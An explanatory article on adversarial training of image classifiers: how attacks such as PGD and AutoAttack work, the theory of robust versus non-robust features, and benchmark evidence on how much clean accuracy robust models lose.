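# Robust but less general features: how adversarial training can cost a model accuracy on clean data

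## What is adversarial training, and what makes a feature robust or general?

Adversarial training is a way to train machine-learning models, most often neural networks that classify images, to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered the input to fool them. During training, an algorithm alters each example, within a set limit, to make the current model's error as large as possible, and the model learns from the altered copy. Networks trained this way usually do worse on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared them with similar, conventionally trained networks on four standard tests and found that their accuracy on such inputs was lower by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average.

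Some of the patterns that best predict an image's label are fragile, meaning that a tiny change to the image can reverse them. One explanation for the lower accuracy on clean images is that adversarial training makes the network drop these patterns in favour of sturdier ones, which predict the label less well.

### A panda and a gibbon

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For every colour value in the image, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it in that direction by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence according to the review *Adversarial Examples*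 (2018). Researchers call an input like this an adversarial example.

Small changes to an input can have a large effect partly because they add up. Suppose a model just multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Even if ε is small, the shift can be large because n is large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of 0.007 shifts the total by about a thousand times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size changes the total very little because its effects mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply to them.

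### The two losses and one step of training

A loss L(x, y; θ) measures how wrong a model with weights θ is on an input x whose true label is y. Standard training looks for weights that make the loss small on average over the data distribution D:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

The adversarial loss, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set beside the standard one, puts a maximum inside the average:

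$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

Here δ is the alteration and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure that change. With the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, ε limits the change to each value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. With the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Such limits are meant to ensure that no permitted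 alteration changes what the picture shows.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did this with projected gradient descent (PGD) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8, so a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

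1. The algorithm starts at a random point in that range, say 125.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every value in the image whether raising it would raise the loss. If so, the value goes up by a fixed step of 2, to 127. If not, it goes down by 2.
3. It computes the gradient again at the new image and takes another step. A second move upward would give 129, which is outside the range, so the algorithm sets the value back to 128. This is the "projection".
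4. After seven such steps it stops and keeps the altered image.

In symbols, with step size α and Π for the projection back into the allowed set, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y;\theta))\big)$$

The algorithm then updates the weights much as in ordinary training. It holds the altered image fixed, keeps the original label, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on that image. The attack starts afresh on the next batch of images, using the new weights. By Danskin's theorem, a weight update at the true worst case lowers the adversarial loss for smooth functions. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, and seven steps of PGD find only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

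The repeated steps take a lot of computation because each needs its own gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with a single step, but Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, a network trained that way overfits to the narrow set of alterations one step can produce and has no resistance to PGD.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget.

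An attack measures robust accuracy only against the alterations it tries. Covering every possible alteration is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, as Croce and colleagues point out. Any actual attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because when it fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same budget, its robust accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

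PGD can fail much more badly than that. Its fixed step size may suit one network and not another. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is also a problem, because it goes flat when a network is extremely confident. The gradient then rounds to zero and the attack has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built AutoAttack to get round both difficulties. It runs four attacks:

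- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that stays the same when a network scales its outputs up or down;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the predicted label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it, and the user has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models. For 48 of them, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. One of these models had a robust accuracy of 89.5% against the first attack alone, 31.4% in its own paper, and zero against all four attacks. The defences that did best were mostly variations on adversarial training with PGD.

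RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation, and Bunzel still describes it in 2026 as widely accepted. Passing it is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove robustness. RobustBench excludes models with random components or without usable gradients, because standard attacks can fail on them even when they are no more robust. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, since even simple detectors spot nearly all the images that AutoAttack alters that much.

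### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. How furry an image looks would be one. They take the case of two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

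$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst alteration in the allowed set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

The "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any γ ≥ 0.

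Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial dataset that has one feature of each kind and is simple enough to analyze by hand. The first input value, x₁, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The next d values each equal the label times a small number η, plus random noise with variance one. As an example, we can set d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06.

The usefulness of x₁ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The attacker can push the value 0.06 towards the wrong label, which lowers the usefulness to 0.84, so x₁ is a robust feature. A shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of +1 or −1, so x₁ still predicts the label 95% of the time.

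Each of the other values alone predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time, but averaging them cancels out most of the noise. The average centres on 0.03 times the label with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label in 99.9% of cases. Scaled to variance one, it has a usefulness of about 0.95, higher than that of x₁. But the attacker can shift all 10,000 values by 0.06 towards the wrong label, which moves the average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. Its usefulness then drops to −0.95 and its accuracy to 0.1%, so the average is a useful but non-robust feature.

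Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the attack budget. With a budget of 0.02 instead of 0.06, the average would predict the label 84% of the time under attack, so it would count as robust.

A model that minimises the standard loss will use any feature that correlates with the label on clean data, whether or not that feature is robust. The adversarial loss penalises reliance on non-robust features, because the attacker can exploit them to cause errors.

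Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are broader than the intuition behind them. For example, the sum of a robust feature that predicts the label and a fragile one that predicts nothing can qualify as a useful, non-robust feature, even though everything predictive in it is robust. They argue that their experiments rule this out for the features they studied, because networks that learned from fragile patterns alone still did well on normal test images.

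### Two meanings of "less general"

In the artificial dataset, x₁ is less general than the average because it is right less often on new, unaltered examples from the same distribution (95% against 99.9%). "Less general" has this meaning in the argument about robust features, so clean accuracy measures how general a feature is.

People also say that a model fails to generalise when it breaks down on new kinds of data. In their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter stress that people use machine learning on different distributions from the ones they train it on. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) give the example of a classifier whose training pictures show mallards on water and penguins on snow. It labels a mallard on snow as a penguin. This failure under distribution shift involves no attacker, and test images from the original distribution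 would not reveal it. Croce and colleagues similarly separate a related case, natural corruptions of images, from attacks. They rank models separately on these corruptions, using average instead of worst-case performance.

A feature can be robust to changes within a budget and still fail under distribution shift. For example, the water behind a duck would probably survive a change of 8/255 per colour value, so it would count as robust by the definition above, but it fails as a feature when the duck is on snow.

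### Three claims in one argument

The explanation of the lost accuracy joins together three claims, and any of them could be false while another is true.

1. **Reliance:** under adversarial training, the model comes to rely on different features, with robust ones taking the place of non-robust ones.
2. **Simplicity:** the predictor that results is simpler.
3. **Cost:** the loss of clean accuracy follows from the change of features.

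Tsipras and colleagues claimed in 2018 that adversarial training makes a model rely less on non-robust features, arguing that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different representations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) extends this claim into a causal chain in which the network abandons non-robust features, has fewer features to represent, and therefore needs less superposition (storing more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions). Some researchers already take the claim for granted. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, uses adversarial training to reduce a model's reliance on non-robust features and test how performance changes.

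Simplicity is harder to define, because the word covers several measurable things. One is the number of features a network represents. Another is the character of each feature. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) describes the features of robust networks as simpler and more generic. A third is the size of the circuit, the part of a network's internal wiring that is enough to reproduce a given behaviour. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured representations and circuits separately in a small language model because neither need follow from the other. A fourth is the complexity of the boundary a classifier draws between classes. Mądry and colleagues expected adversarial training to make this boundary more complicated, since it needs more bends to avoid a whole box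 around each data point than to separate the points alone. A network could well represent fewer features and still draw a more complicated boundary.

A network might switch features and lose accuracy for an unrelated reason. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness and clean accuracy conflict because of the distribution itself, and no amount of data removes the conflict. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem where, given infinite data, a single predictor does well on both clean and altered inputs. Adversarial training on a finite sample still lowered clean accuracy. The problem is convex, so the drop must come from a shortage of examples rather than a failure of the optimiser.

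## How much accuracy on clean data does adversarial training cost?

To measure how much clean accuracy a network loses through adversarial training, we need to know how it would have scored without it, but papers on robustness rarely report that number. Bunzel compiled these numbers for VanillaBench in July 2026. The benchmark subtracts a reference accuracy from the clean accuracy of each of 186 robust models from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. The models span four tracks, each with its own dataset and attack budget. One of the datasets, CIFAR-100, has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in a hundred classes.

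Bunzel took some of the reference accuracies from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results: those of the best standard model for each dataset, the median model and the median of the top ten, with and without models trained on outside data. Bunzel also looked up the accuracy of the best standard model published by the year of each robust model, and the accuracy that the robust model's own architecture reaches after standard training. On average, the robust models were less accurate than every reference. Matching by year made almost no difference, because standard models had already reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 by 2020 and 91.0% on ImageNet by 2022.

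The table shows how far the robust models fell short on average, in percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Gap to the best standard model | Gap to the same architecture | Same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
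| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

### Comparing like with like

The gap to the best standard model mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in size, design and pretraining. The largest gap on CIFAR-10 is 54.8 points, between the record of 99.5% and the 44.7% clean accuracy that RobustBench lists for a five-layer network. But nobody would expect a five-layer network to get near the record after standard training either. Comparing models with the same architecture removes much of this problem, so it better measures the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the average gap is about a third smaller in this comparison.

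The matched figures are also imperfect, because 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match are compared only with a proxy, a related architecture whose standard accuracy is known. Many of the strongest robust models are WideResNets, convolutional networks whose names give their depth and width. The WideResNet-70-16 has no published standard accuracy, so Bunzel uses that of the WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34% on CIFAR-10. But the much smaller WideResNet-28-10 has a reference accuracy of 96.0%, so the proxy probably makes the gap look too small.

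On CIFAR-100 the error is larger and in the opposite direction. VanillaBench lists the most robust model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, as 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference of 95.34%, which is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest matched gap on the track, 34.48 points, suggests the same mistake, because RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 60.86%, exactly 34.48 points below 95.34%. The average of 17.5 points is therefore too high. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is a safer estimate, although it is based on only ten models.

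Training recipes differ too, because Bunzel took the reference accuracies from papers and public code collections and did not retrain any pairs of networks under the same conditions. RobustBench lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78%, 1.2 points below Bunzel's figure for the same architecture. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose the original torchvision weights over newer ones trained with an improved recipe, so standard training can now do better than some of these references.

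Extra data also blurs the comparison. About a quarter of the robust models on the two ℓ∞ CIFAR tracks are listed as using outside data, and that count excludes synthetic images. The model that RobustBench ranks first on CIFAR-10 trained on 300 million images from a generative model but is marked as having no extra data. The original WideResNets were trained without extra data of either kind, so the gap for these models probably understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The ImageNet average of 8.5 points is the most trustworthy in the table, because all the matches on that track are exact and 29 of its 30 models used no extra data.

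In a few cases, a robust model was more accurate on clean data than its matched reference. Bunzel reports two, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and by 0.39 points on ImageNet, and elsewhere mentions a third, by 0.17 points on the same CIFAR-10 track. Both CIFAR-10 cases use proxies instead of exactly matched references. Among the exact matches on that track, every robust model is at least 0.84 points less accurate than its reference. The ImageNet case is an exact match, but its margin is smaller than the 1.2-point difference between two published figures for the same standard WideResNet.

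### The strongest models so far

The averages include old and failed defences. Four models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 2%, and others are hybrids such as MixedNUTS, which combine a robust network with a standard one. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in VanillaBench have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98. The ten are only about two points behind the standard WideResNets, although most of them had synthetic images in their training data.

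The most robust of these models by AutoAttack has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. It is a network that had already been adversarially trained before MeanSparse was added, an operation that removes small variations of the internal features around their average. RobustBench also records the results of attacks tailored to a particular defence, because a defence could otherwise be designed to withstand AutoAttack in particular. One such attack lowered this model's robust accuracy to 73.1%, which puts the network without MeanSparse in first place, with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. That network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

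In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues got higher clean and robust accuracy with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained it with 50 million synthetic images. It reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% robust accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 82.5% and 44.1% on CIFAR-100.

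A robust transformer now nearly matches the standard WideResNet-28-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images and beats it on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training may still lower clean accuracy, however. Testing this fairly would require comparing the transformer with an identical one given standard training on the same images, and the tables of Wu and colleagues include no such model. The best standard models are still ahead by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 on CIFAR-100.

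On ImageNet, the most robust model in VanillaBench has a clean accuracy of 78.8% and a robust accuracy of 62.1%. Researchers still use models from this catalogue. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used 17 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench and four with results from another benchmark, ARES.

### Harder datasets and stronger attacks

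CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size, and the ℓ∞ tracks use the same budget for both. Among exact matches, the gap in clean accuracy grows from 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. But the proportional increase in errors is larger on CIFAR-10, because a standard network makes far fewer mistakes there. Adversarial training roughly triples the error rate on CIFAR-10, from about 4% to 12%, and raises it by about two thirds on CIFAR-100, from about 22% to 36%.

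The table alone can't show how difficulty affects the gap, because the datasets differ in other ways too. ImageNet has a thousand classes and a gap of only 8.5 points, but its attacker has half the budget of CIFAR-10's, and its training set has over a million images, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

The effect of attack strength is easier to isolate, because two tracks use CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. An attacker who moves all of them by 8/255 makes a change with an ℓ2 length of

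$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74,$$

about three and a half times the limit of 0.5 on the ℓ2 track. The average gap is correspondingly smaller there, at 4.0 points instead of 7.9 among exact matches. Wu and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They trained a smaller transformer against each kind of attack, with the same amount of synthetic data and for the same length of time. Its clean accuracy was 96.7% with the ℓ2 budget and 94.9% with the ℓ∞ budget.

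### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, such as

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

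N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The loss L combines errors on clean and altered images, so the formula doesn't predict clean accuracy separately.

The fit suggested that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computing budget, a network of 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, about one point higher than the older network, which had 267 million. Its clean accuracy was 93.1%, almost the same as the older network's 93.3%. A bigger computing budget and more images then produced the model that now leads the leaderboard.

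But the formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current in 2024.

To see where the limit comes from, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object in the label, and some showed an object of a different class. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The human test was small and the participants were the researchers, but many of the images are obviously invalid. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

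Bartoldson and colleagues found in preliminary results that attacks during training also produce invalid images. The network would then learn to label a picture "horse" when it no longer shows one, which could cause mistakes on clean images even if the network had not replaced any fragile features with robust ones.

Later scaling studies looked at other kinds of robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) examined networks whose robustness can be proved mathematically and found that each doubling of the data helped less than the one before. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks visibly altered images, for example with geometric masks, and had no limit on the size of the change. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified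 an image it had previously classified correctly. The success rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points with ten times more training data and 13.4 points with ten times more parameters. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the first figure partly reflects model size. Most of the models had not gone through adversarial training, so the study shows how robustness changes with scale but not how much accuracy adversarial training loses on clean data.

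### One gap, several possible causes

VanillaBench measures the size of the gap but doesn't identify its causes. Poor training settings can account for some of the gap. When Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer with SGD, the usual optimiser for WideResNets, its clean accuracy was 75.1%. With another optimiser, Lion, it was 94.4%. Someone who had tried only SGD might have attributed that 19-point difference to adversarial training.

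They also varied β, a weight in their training method, TRADES, which adds the error on the clean image to β times a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. A higher β is meant to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, but robust accuracy also fell, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images that it classified correctly but that an attacker could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget. Changing the strength of the attack on these images during training affected clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness. When they weakened the attack on the remaining images, robustness dropped sharply. They think that full-strength attacks on the borderline images make the boundary between classes needlessly complicated.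 If the network had lost accuracy only by giving up fragile features, regaining that accuracy should have made it less robust.

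## Why would training prefer a robust feature that predicts less well?

The adversarial loss penalises reliance on features that an attacker can reverse, so a less predictive feature that survives the attack can be the better choice. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial dataset in which we can calculate exactly when this happens.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

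$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

As before, p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Averaging the faint values gives a clean accuracy of Φ(η√d) = Φ(3) = 99.87%, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers the mean signal to η − ε, so the robust accuracy is

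$$\Phi\big((\eta-\varepsilon)\sqrt{d}\big)$$

With ε = 0.06 this is Φ(−3), or 0.13%, while the strong feature x₁ stays at 95% for any budget below 1.

### Where the switch begins to pay

The average's accuracy falls to 95% when (0.03 − ε) × 100 = 1.645, which gives ε ≈ 0.0136. A model that can use only the average or only x₁ should use the average when ε is below that value and x₁ when ε is above it.

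But a model can also combine them. For budgets below η, the predictor with the highest possible robust accuracy takes the sign of

$$\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}\cdot\mathrm{sgn}(x_1)+(\eta-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=2}^{d+1}x_i$$

The weight on the faint values shrinks as the budget grows and reaches zero at ε = η. The table compares the three predictors.

| Budget ε | Average alone, attacked | x₁ alone, attacked | Best combination, attacked | Best combination, clean |
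|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.025 | 69.1% | 95% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The best combination keeps some weight on the faint values well past 0.0136, and almost all of the loss in clean accuracy comes between 0.02 and 0.03. At 0.03 the attacker can cancel the faint signal exactly, so the 10,000 values look the same for both labels and no predictor can do better than 95% under attack.

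*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variation of this dataset with the same pattern. The best predictor on clean data uses both kinds of feature and is 94.4% accurate, while a predictor that uses only the robust feature is 88.0% accurate with or without an attack.

### Why a linear model drops faint features

The same reasoning applies to linear models in general. A linear model that predicts the sign of w·x is correct when the margin, y(w·x), is positive. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction hurts, so the worst-case margin is

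$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

Let μᵢ be the mean signal of feature i, meaning the average of y·xᵢ. A weight with the right sign adds |wᵢ||μᵢ| to the average margin, and the attack takes away ε|wᵢ|. The net contribution is

$$|w_i|\,(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon)$$

Weight on a feature whose mean signal is below ε therefore lowers the margin. When ε is 0.06, each unit of weight on x₁ adds 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84 to the margin, while each unit on a faint value subtracts 0.03.

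Averaging the faint values cancels most of their noise but none of the attacker's changes, which all point in the same direction.

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) worked out the best robust linear classifier for two classes with normally distributed features of equal variance. Each weight is the feature's mean moved towards zero by the budget ε, or zero if the mean is smaller than ε. For example, if ε is 0.06, features with means of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.03 get weights of 0.44, 0.04 and 0. The robust classifier therefore drops the weakest feature and relies less on the middle one relative to the strongest.

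The result depends on the norm. With an ℓ2 budget, the attack lowers the margin by ε times the length of the weight vector, no matter how the weight is spread over the features. Dobriban and colleagues found that if the two classes are equally common, the best classifier on clean data is also the best one under this attack. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, an ℓ2 budget reverses which feature is robust. An attacker with a budget just above 1 can always flip the sign of x₁, so x₁ has a robust accuracy of zero. Spreading the same budget over the 10,000 faint values moves each one by only 0.01, so their average still predicts the label 97.7% of the time.

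Networks trained against ℓ2-bounded attacks still lose about four points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. This drop must have a cause other than many faint signals that an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse all at once.

Dobriban and colleagues also found that clean accuracy can fall without any change of features. If one class is more common than the other, the best robust classifier under an ℓ2 attack keeps the same relative weights on the features but shifts its threshold in favour of the common class. With three classes in a row, it may never predict the middle one. An attacker can push any input out of a region narrower than 2ε, so a middle region that narrow gives no correct predictions under attack and shrinks the regions for the other two classes. In one of their examples, never predicting the middle class reduces errors under attack even though that class makes up 30% of the data. A drop in clean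 accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has switched features.

### Two theorems

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict in their dataset affects every classifier, linear or not. By their Theorem 2.1, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η. For p = 0.95, the factor in front of δ is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% the bound is also 95%, which is what x₁ alone achieves.

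The proof uses an attacker who subtracts 2ηy from every faint value. This changes each value's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the values are distributed exactly as they would be for the opposite label.

Sometimes x₁ points to one label and the faint values point to the other. In clean data, this happens only when x₁ is wrong, which is 5% of the time, so a classifier should follow the faint values. Under attack, it happens whenever x₁ is right, which is 95% of the time, so a classifier should follow x₁. Because the inputs look the same in both cases, a classifier cannot follow the faint values on clean data and x₁ under attack.

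Suppose it follows x₁ in a share b of the conflicts. When x₁ and the faint values agree, suppose it predicts the opposite of both in a share a of cases. Then

$$\text{clean error}=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad \text{robust accuracy}\le pb+(1-p)a$$

Because p is at least one half, the second quantity is at most p/(1 − p) times the first. The theorem then follows if the clean error is at most δ. The proof does not involve a training set, so more data cannot remove the conflict.

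Theorem 2.2 describes what training finds for the soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is max(0, 1 − margin) plus a penalty on large weights. Tsipras and colleagues assume that p is at most 0.975 and that η is at least 4/√d, which is 0.04 for d = 10,000, slightly above the value used here. They also scale the standard classifier's weights to length one. Minimising the standard loss then gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1% for budgets of at least 2η. Minimising the adversarial loss gives a classifier that uses only x₁ and has an accuracy of p on both clean and attacked inputs.

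Standard training puts most of the weight on the faint values because x₁ is sometimes wrong and their combined signal can override it. In adversarial training, the attack reduces each faint value's mean signal to η − ε, which is negative. Weight on these values can then only raise the average loss, and removing it also lowers the penalty on large weights.

### Checks on real images

To see whether real data behave similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the budget was 0.2. After standard training, the classifier had 92.1% clean accuracy and 15.0% robust accuracy on new digits. It gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 74.7%, and the classifier it produced gave no weight to pixels whose correlation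 with the label was below a threshold, as the derivation predicts.

The published results list this classifier's clean accuracy on new digits as 70.05%, which is lower than its robust accuracy. That is impossible, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so we can't tell from these results how much clean accuracy the classifier lost on new digits. On the training digits, its clean accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 98.4% after standard training.

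In a second experiment, Tsipras and colleagues ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and trained a classifier on only the top ones, using standard training. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With few enough pixels, the classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one. The training method stayed the same, so the choice of features alone must have changed both clean accuracy and robustness.

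Some of the weak correlations were probably accidents of a small training set. In N tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails typically differ by around √N. A pixel can correlate with the label by a similar chance imbalance, and a standard classifier will use that correlation. Dropping such a pixel doesn't reduce accuracy on new digits, so only pixels with a real but weak signal can explain the lost accuracy.

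The derivation also implies that a larger budget should disqualify more features. Tsipras and colleagues trained deep networks on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% |
| 2/255 | 89.6% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% |

Training without clean images explains only part of the drop. When half of each batch was clean, clean accuracy at the largest budget recovered to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. These numbers fit the switch, but they are weak evidence for it, because almost any explanation of the lost accuracy would predict a bigger loss from a stronger attack.

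### When training does not settle

Theorem 2.2 assumes that training finds the minimum of the adversarial loss. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied what happens if it doesn't. They treated adversarial training as a game between an attacker, who alters each input to raise the loss, and a defender, who chooses the weights of a linear model to lower it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone.

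Their result holds for any features, normally distributed or not, that have opposite means in the two classes and are independent of one another once the label is fixed. They call a feature non-robust if the size of its mean is at most ε. They proved that an equilibrium exists, that every equilibrium has the same classifier, and that this classifier gives zero weight to all non-robust features.

In the paper's equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, so the new mean is zero and the feature carries no signal. If the attacker instead used a full budget of 0.06, a mean of 0.03 would become −0.03, and the defender could use the reversed feature by giving it a negative weight.

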